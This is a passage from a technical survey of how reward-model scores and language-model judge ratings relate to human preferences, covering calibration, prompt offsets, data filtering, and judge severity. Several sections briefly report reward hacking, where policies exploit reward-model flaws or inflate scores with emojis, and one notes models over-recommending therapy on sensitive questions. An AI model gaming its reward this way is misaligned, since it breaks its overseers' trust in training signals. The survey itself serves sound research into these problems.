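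The exact size of a large gap is harder to trust. One prompt in the data asks for the home address of the singer Demi Lovato, and the average gap between refusing and giving an address is 9.16. If that gap is read as log-odds, about one person in 9,500 would choose the response that gives an address. Tests on groups of 500 pairs can't check a probability that small. The standard deviation across the ten models was 0.99 for this pair, compared with 0.22 for a pair whose average gap was close to zero.

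"Preference strength" is also a misleading name for what this experiment measured. GPT-4 only picked the better response, so the results show how reliably a gap predicts a label, not how much better anyone found the response. Some pairs may have large gaps because they are easy to judge. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained a reward model on only the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps, its training loss fell quickly while its loss on other pairs rose. They suspect that the large-gap pairs contain simple surface patterns.

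### Calibration and accuracy on RewardBench 2

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested the calibration of many public reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark whose prompts mostly come with four responses, one of them correct. The study used the Bradley-Terry models from the benchmark's leaderboard and left out the Ties category, where several responses can be correct.

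The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, converts the scores of four responses into probabilities that can be tested. It divides each response's strength (e to the power of its score) by the sum of all four strengths. If the scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0, the top response has a 71% chance of being the best of the four, but an 88% chance of beating any one of the others. The formula in the paper's appendix uses reward scores in place of strengths, which is correct only if those scores are already exponentiated. Thies and colleagues pooled the probabilities for all four positions into ten bins and compared them with how often the corresponding responses were correct.

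Reward models with a lower ECE usually had higher accuracy. The correlation was strong, but it varied between task categories. The models' rankings by ECE and by accuracy were most similar on Safety and on Focus, which tests whether a model can detect off-topic answers. They were least similar on Math and on Precise Instruction Following, where a response has to meet constraints that a program could check. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because safety and relevance are matters of degree, which a model's confidence can reflect, while a small mistake can make a mathematical answer completely wrong.

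These category results compare reward models with each other. They don't show that score gaps are better calibrated on safety prompts than on mathematics, because the study doesn't report a separate ECE for each category.

The overall link between calibration and accuracy is also partly arithmetic. A model that always gives its top response a 90% chance is calibrated only if that response is correct about 90% of the time. If two overconfident models have equally wide score spreads, the more accurate one will have the lower ECE. Calibration adds the most information beyond accuracy when two models are about equally accurate but differ in how widely their scores are spread.

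RewardBench 2 also counts each response as right or wrong, even when people disagree about it. If 60% of people would prefer one response, a prediction of 60% would be perfectly calibrated to people, but the benchmark doesn't record that split. It also counts harmless and dangerous errors the same, so a low ECE here isn't evidence that score gaps reflect how serious a mistake is.

### When one rescaling is enough

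Score gaps can fail to match how often people agree in three ways, and each needs a different fix. All the gaps may be too large or too small by the same factor, as in the example with 1,000 pairs. The error may depend on the kind of prompt or response. Or the scores may stop predicting people's choices once responses become unlike the training data.

Errors in score gaps are easiest to fix when every gap is off by the same factor. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 186,000 responses from real conversations with chatbots. A language model had assigned each response one of four satisfaction levels, coded from 1 to 4, based on the user's next message. The reward model's score is the expected level, so gaps can't exceed 3 and are measured in satisfaction levels instead of log-odds.

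If we read a WildReward gap of 0.2 as log-odds anyway, it predicts 55% agreement. But on one part of RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired responses, about half of the pairs had gaps above 0.2, and the higher-scoring response was the right one in 87% of them. The gaps are informative, but they need a different unit. Peng and colleagues converted them with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to known outcomes:

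predicted agreement = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × gap + b))

The number a stretches or shrinks every gap by the same factor. If the order of the two responses is arbitrary, b should be zero, since otherwise two responses with equal scores would not get 50% each. Peng and colleagues fitted a and b on half of the pairs and tested them on the other half, where the ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. Training on ordered levels also did well in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, where the best model's ECE on RewardBench was 5.18%.

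Both halves of the WildReward test came from the same benchmark, so the result shows that one rescaling works for similar pairs. The same value of a might not suit a different mix of prompts. The fitted probabilities are also the chances that the benchmark labels a response as better, and that label is the same whether the response is slightly better or far better.

If all score gaps are too large or too small by the same factor, the damage in training is limited, because developers can compensate by changing beta, which they usually have to choose by experiment anyway.

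### When the error depends on the prompt or the response

Suppose a reward model predicts that people will agree with its preference 75% of the time on 500 pairs of programs and 500 pairs of poems. People agree with it on 85% of the program pairs and 65% of the poem pairs. Across all 1,000 pairs, they agree 75% of the time, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, although the model is 10 points off in both domains. Widening all the score gaps would make its predictions more accurate for programs but less accurate for poems.

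*Chinese Decision* (2026) measured this kind of cancellation in a family of language models that give probabilities for decisions. These are not reward models, but the statistics are the same. In one case the pooled ECE was 0.28%, while the ECE within each domain ranged from 1.1% to 4.0%. For the smallest model, using one rescaling for all domains improved calibration on general and legal questions but raised the ECE from 0.17% to 1.13% on medical questions and from 1.50% to 3.06% on financial ones. The paper recommends reporting the error for each domain and fitting a separate rescaling for each when the domain is known.

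Separate rescalings still don't help if something other than quality adds to the gap. Length is the best-known example. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) treat each score as the sum of an underlying reward and a bonus that depends only on the number of characters. They estimate the bonus with a local regression, which in effect averages the scores of responses of about the same length, and then subtract it from the score.

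Suppose two answers score 3.1 and 1.1, and that answers as long as the first average 2.5 while answers as long as the second average 1.3. Length accounts for 1.2 of the 2-point gap, leaving 0.8, and the predicted preference for the first answer falls from 88% to 69%.

Across 33 Bradley-Terry reward models, the average strength of the correlation between length and score on RewardBench was 0.29. Huang and colleagues reduced it to 0.02 with a method that requires no new training. The best version of the method, which also subtracted a fixed penalty per character, raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points. The method improved nearly all of the models.

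The method assumes that quality is unrelated to length in the data used for the regression. If longer answers are better on average because they contain more useful detail, subtracting the length bonus removes some real quality. People may also like long answers just for their length, in which case the original gap could predict their choices better, even though the corrected gap measures quality better. Huang and colleagues call their method calibration, but they tested whether it improves rankings and did not compute an ECE.

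Part of a gap can also come from which language model wrote the response. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared reward scores with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. Elo ratings use the same logistic curve as Bradley-Terry scores but a different unit. Bai and colleagues note that a score gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small open model, had a rating 57 points below GPT-4o-mini's, so people should prefer its answers about 42% of the time. Zhu and colleagues scored answers from both models with a Skywork reward model and averaged the predicted probabilities that the small model would win. The mismatch they report implies that this average was about 79%.

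To correct this, they looked for a single number to add to all the small model's scores so that the predicted win rate would match the Elo ratings. They used the adjusted scores to relabel pairs of responses and trained the reward model further on the new labels. Their measure of mismatch, the error in the win rate divided by the largest possible error, fell from 0.639 to 0.03, and accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 69.9% to 71.5%. When they instead trained the model further on actual votes from Chatbot Arena, the mismatch fell only to 0.459 and accuracy dropped to 60.4%.

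The mismatch varied by category of prompt, from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.74 on code and 0.89 on factual questions. If the target was the overall Elo rating in every category, some of this variation may reflect real differences in how well models do on each kind of task. But correcting each category separately raised accuracy by another 0.9 points, which suggests that at least some of the distortion depends on the category.

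Formatting seems to explain part of the advantage. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the responses the reward model scored higher as in those it scored lower. Afterwards the ratio was 0.6. In reinforcement learning, a single language model writes all the responses, so a constant bonus for that model's responses would cancel out of every score gap, but a bonus for emojis or bold text would not, because the language model can learn to use more of them.

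Elo ratings are a useful check on reward model scores because they come from human votes. Adjusting the scores to match Elo ratings can correct the predicted rate at which one language model beats another. But because Elo ratings are based on wins and losses, matching them adds no information about how much people gain from the better answer.

### When responses leave the range of the training data

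The range of the training data matters because reinforcement learning changes the responses a reward model has to score. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a public reward model on summaries, then translated the texts or the summaries from English into French, Spanish and German.

| Texts to summarize | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
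|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did more harm than unfamiliar prompts. The ECE was 14.5% even on ordinary English summaries, so reward models do not always have the close fit that Bai and colleagues found for their helpfulness models.

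LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the responses. When they changed a few words, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. When they changed many, its confidence fell too, and its calibration became excellent. The result for heavy changes is less certain, because the original labels may no longer apply to badly scrambled text. The overconfidence after small changes is more relevant to training, where a language model starts from familiar responses and gradually moves away from them.

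Training also favours responses that the reward model scores too highly. Suppose a language model can write 100 equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring answer will typically score about 1.25 above the average. This gap implies that 78% of people would prefer it to an average answer, but the true figure is 50%. A second reward model with independent errors would, on average, score that answer no higher than the others.

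Bai and colleagues used this idea to test their reward models. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained language models to maximize one reward model's scores and checked the results with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher average scores than the one used for checking. Larger reward models were more robust.

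Both halves came from the same annotators and the same kinds of responses, so the two reward models probably shared some errors, which this test can't detect. Bai and colleagues therefore also asked people to compare language models from different stages of training. People preferred the later models, but not at the rates the reward scores predicted.

The scores left the range of the training data sooner for some kinds of prompt than for others. Earlier in the project, harmlessness scores had reached the top of that range while helpfulness scores were still well inside it. Many of the resulting language models gave exaggerated answers to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

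Rescaling the old scores can't make gaps between high scores match how often people agree, because the data include few human choices between high-scoring responses. About once a week, Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons of responses from their latest language models and retrained the reward models. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, people clearly preferred a language model trained with some of these newer comparisons to one trained with only the original kind.

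Accuracy was 67% on the newer responses and 74% on the original ones, but this difference does not by itself show poor calibration. Better responses tend to be closer in quality, and a reward model that predicts 67% agreement is calibrated if the actual rate is 67%.

Even when scores match people's choices, Bai and colleagues wrote that there was "no good reason" to use them directly as the reward, but they did so for simplicity and because earlier work had. They expected that penalizing bad behaviour more strongly might be better, to improve a model's worst responses. A calibrated score doesn't do this by itself, because it reflects how many people reject a response rather than how harmful it is.

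## Comparing scores across prompts and across reward models

A reward model can rank the answers to every prompt correctly and still be a poor guide to which answers in a whole data set are good. Suppose people rate helpfulness from 0 to 4. They give two answers to a cooking question ratings of 2 and 1, and two answers to a legal question ratings of 4 and 3. Two reward models score all four answers:

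| Answer | Human rating | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, better answer | 2 | 3.1 | −1.9 |
| Cooking, worse answer | 1 | 1.1 | −3.9 |
| Legal, better answer | 4 | −4 | 6 |
| Legal, worse answer | 3 | −7 | 3 |

Both models rank the answers to each question correctly, and their score gaps are identical. But if a developer keeps only answers that score above 0, model 1 keeps the two cooking answers, with an average rating of 1.5, and model 2 keeps the two legal answers, with an average of 3.5. The models differ only in their prompt offsets, which cancel whenever two answers to the same prompt are compared.

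### Decisions that pool prompts

Offsets don't affect best-of-n, because all n responses answer the same prompt. They matter when a developer keeps the highest-scoring 30% of a large data set, or when an application hides any answer that scores below a fixed threshold.

Developers also use scores to choose training prompts. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected five million new prompts at ByteDance and selected the 10% with the lowest reward scores. They had found that high scores often came from responses that exploited flaws in the reward model. Score distributions differed between domains, so they normalized the scores within each domain first. This stops one low-scoring domain from supplying most of the prompts, but it also hides any real difference in difficulty between domains.

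Routing means choosing which language model should answer a prompt. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) does this by predicting the average reward each model would get on a prompt. If a router picks the model with the highest prediction for that prompt, the offset cancels. If it instead calls an expensive model whenever the cheap model's predicted reward is below a fixed cutoff, the offsets affect which prompts get the expensive model.

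Average scores can rank language models fairly if all of them answer the same prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) randomly assigned different sets of prompts to five language models in each of 20 trials. The resulting ranking differed from the ranking on all prompts in 0 to 12 of the 20 trials, depending on the reward model. Some of these differences may be real, since a language model can be better at some kinds of prompt than others.

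### What happens when the offsets are removed

The Poolwise procedure tests reward models on pooled decisions. It takes responses to many prompts, keeps a fixed fraction with the highest scores, and averages their human ratings. It separately measures how often the reward model correctly orders two responses to the same prompt.

The main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public data set in which annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each prompt had four responses, and the procedure kept 454 of the 1,512 responses. Random selection gave an average rating of 2.83, and selection by the human ratings gave 3.73. Selection using each of six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave averages between 3.20 and 3.33, roughly half of the possible improvement over random selection.

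Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then tried to remove the offsets. For each prompt, they generated 12 new responses with two small language models, averaged the reward scores of these responses and subtracted that average from the scores of the four original responses. This leaves the order within every prompt unchanged. If the offsets were only noise, the selection should have improved. Instead, the average rating of the kept responses fell for all six reward models:

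| Reward model | Trained on | Share of kept responses replaced | Average rating of those removed | Average rating of those added | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.15 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.15 |
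| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.07 |

The last column is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the two averages before it. The two largest losses came from models trained on comparisons, even though their training objective doesn't constrain the offsets.

The average score of the new responses to a prompt reflects both an arbitrary offset and how good the answers to that prompt tend to be. After the subtraction, a score only shows how much better a response is than a typical answer to the same prompt, so a mediocre answer among terrible ones can outscore a good answer among excellent ones. The selections changed in this direction, with 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 responses coming from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses and 28 to 91 more coming from the third with the worst-rated.

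Most of the room for improvement was also in the choice of prompts. Keeping each reward model's order within prompts but choosing perfectly how many responses to take from each prompt would raise the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only about 0.05. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because only one annotator rated each response and a perfect choice would also exploit that annotator's errors.

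The result mostly held on other data. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows instructions, the share of kept responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. The results were weaker on news summaries, scored by how many key facts they contained. Four models clearly got worse, one got slightly worse and one showed no real change. Two language-model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected HelpSteer responses that were 0.10 and 0.22 points less helpful after the subtraction.

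### Training a reward model on prompt averages

A second experiment changed the offsets during training. When a reward model learns from ratings, its squared-error loss for one prompt splits into two parts. If the error of a response is its score minus its rating, then:

loss = average of (error − average error)² + (average score − average rating)²

Suppose four responses have ratings of 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the model scores them 2, 1, 1 and 0. The gaps between the scores match the gaps between the ratings, so the first part is zero. The average score is 1 and the average rating is 3, so the second part is 2², or 4.

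Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a reward model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One used the full loss, one used average ratings shuffled between prompts, and one left out the second part of the loss. They trained each version five times at two sizes and tested it on 1,123 other prompts, again keeping 30% of the responses.

| Parameters | Average rating used in training | Pairs ordered correctly within prompts | Average rating of kept responses |
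|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 74.7% | 3.23 |
| 1.7 billion | None | 76.1% | 3.23 |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 73.4% | 3.30 |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 73.7% | 3.18 |
| 0.6 billion | None | 74.2% | 3.20 |

At both sizes, the version that ignored prompt averages was best at ordering responses within prompts, but it selected worse data than the version trained on the correct averages. At the larger size, the difference was 0.12 points, about an eighth of the gap between random and perfect selection, and it had the same sign in all five runs. A developer who chose between these reward models by accuracy within prompts, which most benchmarks measure, would pick the wrong one for filtering data.

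The researchers also trained a Bradley-Terry model and a regression model on the same pairs of responses from HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer. When they used each model to pick the best of four responses to every prompt, the picks were about equally good, and the difference of 0.016 points could easily be chance. When they used each model to select 30% of the whole pool of responses, the regression model's selection was 0.18 points better.

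### Why offsets can be informative

Comparison data do not determine the offset for each prompt, but *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* suggests two reasons why a trained network might still score different prompts on a common scale. Training sets usually have many prompts with only a few responses each, so a network may generalize better if it uses one scale for all of them. Some kinds of response, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt.

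For example, suppose a network learns from many comparisons to subtract 3 for a refusal and add 2 for a correct explanation. If all four responses to a new prompt are refusals, they will all get low scores, although no comparison between them requires this. The low average is useful when a developer filters data, because all four responses are unhelpful. This explanation is plausible, but the paper only suggests it and doesn't test it.

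Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that, on HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58 for the six reward models. When they replaced every prompt with one generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful part of the offset therefore seems to depend on how well the responses suit the prompt, rather than on qualities of the responses alone.

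Offsets were much less informative on other data. On a set of Reddit posts, the average reward score of half the replies to a post had a correlation of only 0.00 to 0.09 with the average human vote on the other half, although the average votes on the two halves correlated at 0.54. On HelpSteer2, the average human rating hardly varied between prompts, but differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance in reward scores. The reward models also tended to give lower scores to responses to long prompts, though people rated them about as highly as other responses. A developer can't assume that offsets are useful on new data just because they were useful on HelpSteer.

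Training on absolute labels may help, but the evidence is mixed. Peng and colleagues tested WildReward, which learns from levels of user satisfaction, on 948 responses to different prompts. They measured how often a response a user liked scored higher than one a user disliked. WildReward did much better than the Bradley-Terry models they tried, but it had an advantage because the test labels came from the same kind of conversations and nearly the same labeling process as its training data. In the Poolwise test on HelpSteer, WildReward selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other reward models.

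Another option is to ask annotators to compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues recommend this because two responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than two responses to the same prompt, which makes the comparisons more reliable. Training on these comparisons would also constrain the offsets between prompts. It is less clear, though, what annotators would be judging. Someone choosing between an excellent pancake recipe and a mediocre answer about tenancy law might consider how well each answers its question, or how much each would help the person who asked.

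### Moving a threshold to new data

A fixed threshold depends on offsets even more than a top-30% filter does. If a reward model scores every response in a new data set 2 points higher, the top 30% stays the same, but a threshold chosen on the old data will accept too many responses.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. In the other half, the same thresholds kept between 26% and 35%. On HelpSteer2, the thresholds kept 46% to 60% of the responses for five of the six reward models and about 32% for the sixth.

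This doesn't prove that the scores shifted, because HelpSteer2 may contain more good responses. Its responses, annotators and rating procedure all differ from HelpSteer's. The researchers therefore also measured the share of kept responses with ratings below 2, which they had chosen the thresholds to limit. On HelpSteer2, this share stayed within 5 percentage points of its original value for four of the reward models, but rose from less than 2% to about 8% for DPA-Mistral-7B.

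A developer with a whole data set can take the top-scoring 30% instead of reusing a threshold. A live application has to accept or reject each answer as it arrives, so its developer needs some labeled examples from the application's own prompts to check that the threshold still works.

### The effect on later training is unknown

Better ratings for the selected data don't guarantee a better language model. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected 30% of a training pool twice, once by the original scores and once by the scores minus reference averages. The two selections shared slightly less than half of their data. They used each selection to train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on preferences, then had two language-model judges compare the results.

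The judges didn't prefer either model to the other. This is weak evidence that the selections were equally good, because the models trained on them won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the original language model. If training barely improves a model, the test is unlikely to show which training data were better. The judges were also unreliable, and in one version of the experiment they often changed their answer when the two responses were swapped. One judge gave the same answer in both orders on 22% to 27% of prompts, and the other on 8% to 12%.

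### When agreement comes mostly from the prompts

Developers can also make the opposite mistake of testing scores on data pooled across prompts and then using them to choose between responses to one prompt. Landesberg (2026) studied this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. OpenAI's GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these ratings with the dataset's reference scores.

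The overall correlation was 0.47, which many developers would consider reasonable for a judge. But when the judge chose the best of the four responses, it achieved only 21% of the possible gain:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is the average reference score of the chosen responses. If random choices averaged 0.50 and the best choices averaged 0.70, this judge's choices would average about 0.54. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

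Landesberg split each score into the average for its prompt and the response's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's ratings and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Only the deviations matter for best-of-n, and the correlation between the judge's deviations and the reference deviations was only 0.27.

These numbers show how little the deviations add to the overall correlation. Their contribution is their correlation multiplied by the square root of the two variance shares:

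0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06

The other 0.41 of the 0.47 comes from differences between prompts. If we replaced each of the judge's ratings with the average rating for its prompt, the overall correlation would be about 0.48, slightly higher than before. But all four responses to a prompt would then have the same rating, so we couldn't use the ratings to choose between them.

Ties made the problem worse. The judge used only about 20 ratings and gave both responses the same rating in 67% of same-prompt pairs. When Landesberg had the judge compare two responses directly, recovery on a separate set of pairs rose from 21% to 61%. The judge could therefore detect many differences that its ratings didn't show.

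The overall correlation was also higher than the correlation within prompts for five other judges, though the best of them recovered 69% of the possible gain. Landesberg adjusted the five judges' ratings with an increasing curve to match the reference scores more closely. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because an increasing curve never reverses the order of two responses. Better calibration on pooled data therefore doesn't necessarily improve a judge's best-of-n selection.

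### Different reward models scoring the same text

Scores from different reward models can have completely different ranges. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked ten public reward models to score one-word answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tried every token (a word, part of a word or symbol) in each model's vocabulary, which meant at least 128,000 answers per model. These are results for six of the models, with standard deviations calculated from the variances they report:

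| Reward model | Average score | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.4 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.3 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.6 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.76 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.03 | Below 0.03 | 1.06 |

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. A positive value here means most tokens got low scores and a few got much higher ones.

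The averages don't affect score gaps, but the spreads do. A gap of 1 is about one standard deviation for the newer Skywork model and less than a third of one for the older version, although both have the same developer, base model and size. Someone who switched from one to the other without changing beta could get a very different amount of drift from the reference policy. These spreads come from single-token responses, most of which are strange answers, so the spreads on ordinary responses may be different.

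Rank correlations avoid the problem of units because they use only the order of the scores. Christian and colleagues also had the models score more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two items they rank higher. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.55 between two reward models, so they agreed on about 78% of pairs. Between a reward model and the human ranking, it averaged 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of pairs.

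The reward models thus agreed with each other more than with people. This may be partly because the website's visitors saw pictures and were not a representative sample. But reward models can also share mistakes. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same base model ranked tokens more similarly, even after accounting for their positions on the RewardBench leaderboard. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which compares a reward model based on written criteria with several existing ones, also warns that closer agreement with existing reward models isn't necessarily desirable.

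### Why matching the mean and variance is not enough

A common way to put two reward models on the same scale is to subtract each one's average score and divide by its standard deviation. This gives both sets of scores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but it doesn't make their gaps equal. Suppose two reward models rank five responses in the same order:

| Response | Model 1 score | Model 2 score | Model 1 standardized | Model 2 standardized |
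|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| B | 4 | 1.3 | 0.71 | −0.42 |
| C | 3 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.47 |
| D | 2 | 1.1 | −0.71 | −0.53 |
| E | 1 | 1 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

The two models' rankings are identical, and so are their means and variances after standardizing. But the gap between A and B is 0.71 for model 1 and 2.42 for model 2, while the gap between D and E is 0.71 for model 1 and 0.05 for model 2. The difference in skewness remains because standardizing only shifts and rescales the distribution.

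Matching variances can also make calibrated gaps worse. Suppose one reward model is accurate on code and gives pairs of programs a score gap of 2, which predicts that 88% of people will prefer the higher-scoring program. Another is less accurate and gives the same pairs a gap of 0.5, which predicts 62%. Both models are calibrated if people prefer their higher-scoring programs at those rates. The less accurate model should have smaller gaps. Stretching its gaps to match the other model's would make it predict 88% agreement when the real figure is still 62%.

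The spread of scores also depends on choices unrelated to the quality of the responses. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate 240 generated videos from 1 to 5. Adding written scoring criteria to the instructions increased the standard deviation of its scores for the same videos from 0.26 to 0.47. Adding gibberish responses that the reward model scores very low also raises the standard deviation, which shrinks every gap between sensible responses after standardizing.

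Human choices provide a better common unit. A developer can have people compare pairs of responses, then use their choices to rescale each reward model's gaps. Peng and colleagues rescaled WildReward's gaps similarly, but used a benchmark's labels instead of people's choices. If a single scaling factor per model fits the choices well, a gap of 1 from either model after rescaling predicts that 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring response, at least for people and prompts similar to those in the comparisons. This makes gaps within a prompt comparable between the models, but the offsets between prompts remain arbitrary unless the developer also collects ratings or comparisons across prompts.

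## Ratings given by language-model judges

Unlike a Bradley-Terry score gap, which is measured in log-odds of a preference, a gap between a language-model judge's ratings has no known unit, because the prompt sets the scale. The prompt usually contains a question, a response, a rubric describing good and bad answers, and a scale such as 1 to 5. The rating can be the judge's most likely digit, a digit sampled from its output distribution, or the weighted average that Narayanan used.

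Nothing in this procedure makes the steps on the scale equal. Suppose we could measure quality from 0 to 100, and a generous judge gives a 5 to everything above 70:

| Rating | Range of quality | Average quality, if responses are evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 to 60 | 55 |
| 4 | 60 to 70 | 65 |
| 5 | 70 to 100 | 85 |

If answers rated 3, 4 and 5 have average qualities of 55, 65 and 85, the step from 3 to 4 is 10 points of quality and the step from 4 to 5 is 20. Unequal steps can change which language model looks better. A model that always gets a 4 has the same average rating as a model that gets 3 half the time and 5 half the time, but the first has an average quality of 65 and the second 70. With a strict judge that gives a 3 for quality from 40 to 70, a 4 from 70 to 90 and a 5 only above 90, the averages would be 80 and 75, so the first model would be better.

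### Clustering, ties and unstable repeats

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied how 12 judges use their rating scales. The study used 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Each judge rated every response separately, sampling ten ratings per response, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10.

The most consistent judges gave their most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent gave theirs only 40% to 50% of the time. Ratings also clustered near the top of the ten-point scale. Preferred responses often scored above 8, and some judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8.

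This clustering produced many ties. The table shows how often four of the judges agreed with GPT-4's ranking of a pair, tied the pair, or reversed the ranking.

| Judge | Scale | Same order as GPT-4 | Tied | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1 to 5 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Llama 70B | 1 to 10 | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| Selene 70B | 1 to 5 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Selene 70B | 1 to 10 | 56% | 34% | 10% |
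| Qwen2.5 70B | 1 to 5 | 36% | 52% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1 to 10 | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 17% | 69% | 14% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34% | 34% | 32% |

The ten-point scale broke many ties, but not always correctly. If we settle the remaining ties by coin flip, Llama 70B agrees with GPT-4 on 71% of pairs with the five-point scale and 75% with the ten-point scale. InternLM2.5 20B agrees on 51% with either scale, so the extra distinctions it made on the ten-point scale were almost entirely noise.

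These are older models, and newer judges often err in the other direction. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on seven sets of human ratings with ordered levels. On six of the seven, all three judges gave lower average ratings than people did, possibly because the human raters followed conventions that the rubrics didn't mention.

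Like the reward models that Christian and colleagues tested, the judges agreed with each other more than with people. This was true on all seven sets. On one set, HelpSteer2, a baseline that did not use the responses exactly matched the human rating 60% of the time, while the three judges did so 39% to 55% of the time.

### Severity, and errors that depend on quality

In educational testing, a severe rater is one who gives lower scores than other raters for the same work. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, registered hypotheses and an analysis plan before collecting data, then had 12 language models score 977 student essays in Portuguese three times each. The essays were practice for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam scored from 0 to 1,000.

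The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the essays 30 points above the human scores on average, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below, a difference of 219 points. Yet the two judges' scores correlated almost equally with the human scores, at 0.50 and 0.53. On four sets of English essays, the averages of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the highest and lowest judge averages was 15% to 33% of the scale.

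If a judge is equally severe with every response, its severity cancels out of every score gap. Severity still matters when a developer mixes scores from different judges, or from two versions of one judge. Changing the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points. If a developer made this change halfway through a training run, the average reward could drop sharply even though the responses were no worse.

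A judge's severity changes score gaps when it varies with quality. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them, which shrank the gap between the two groups by 278 points.

Some of that compression is a statistical artifact. Human scores contain errors, so the lowest-scored fifth includes essays that deserved better, and even a perfect judge would score that group higher than the human raters did. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges with a second rater, whose errors should be independent of the first's. All 11 judges in this test still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets. There was no compression on the third set, and the typical judge stretched the scale on the fourth. This exploratory analysis suggests that developers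 have to check for compression on each new task.

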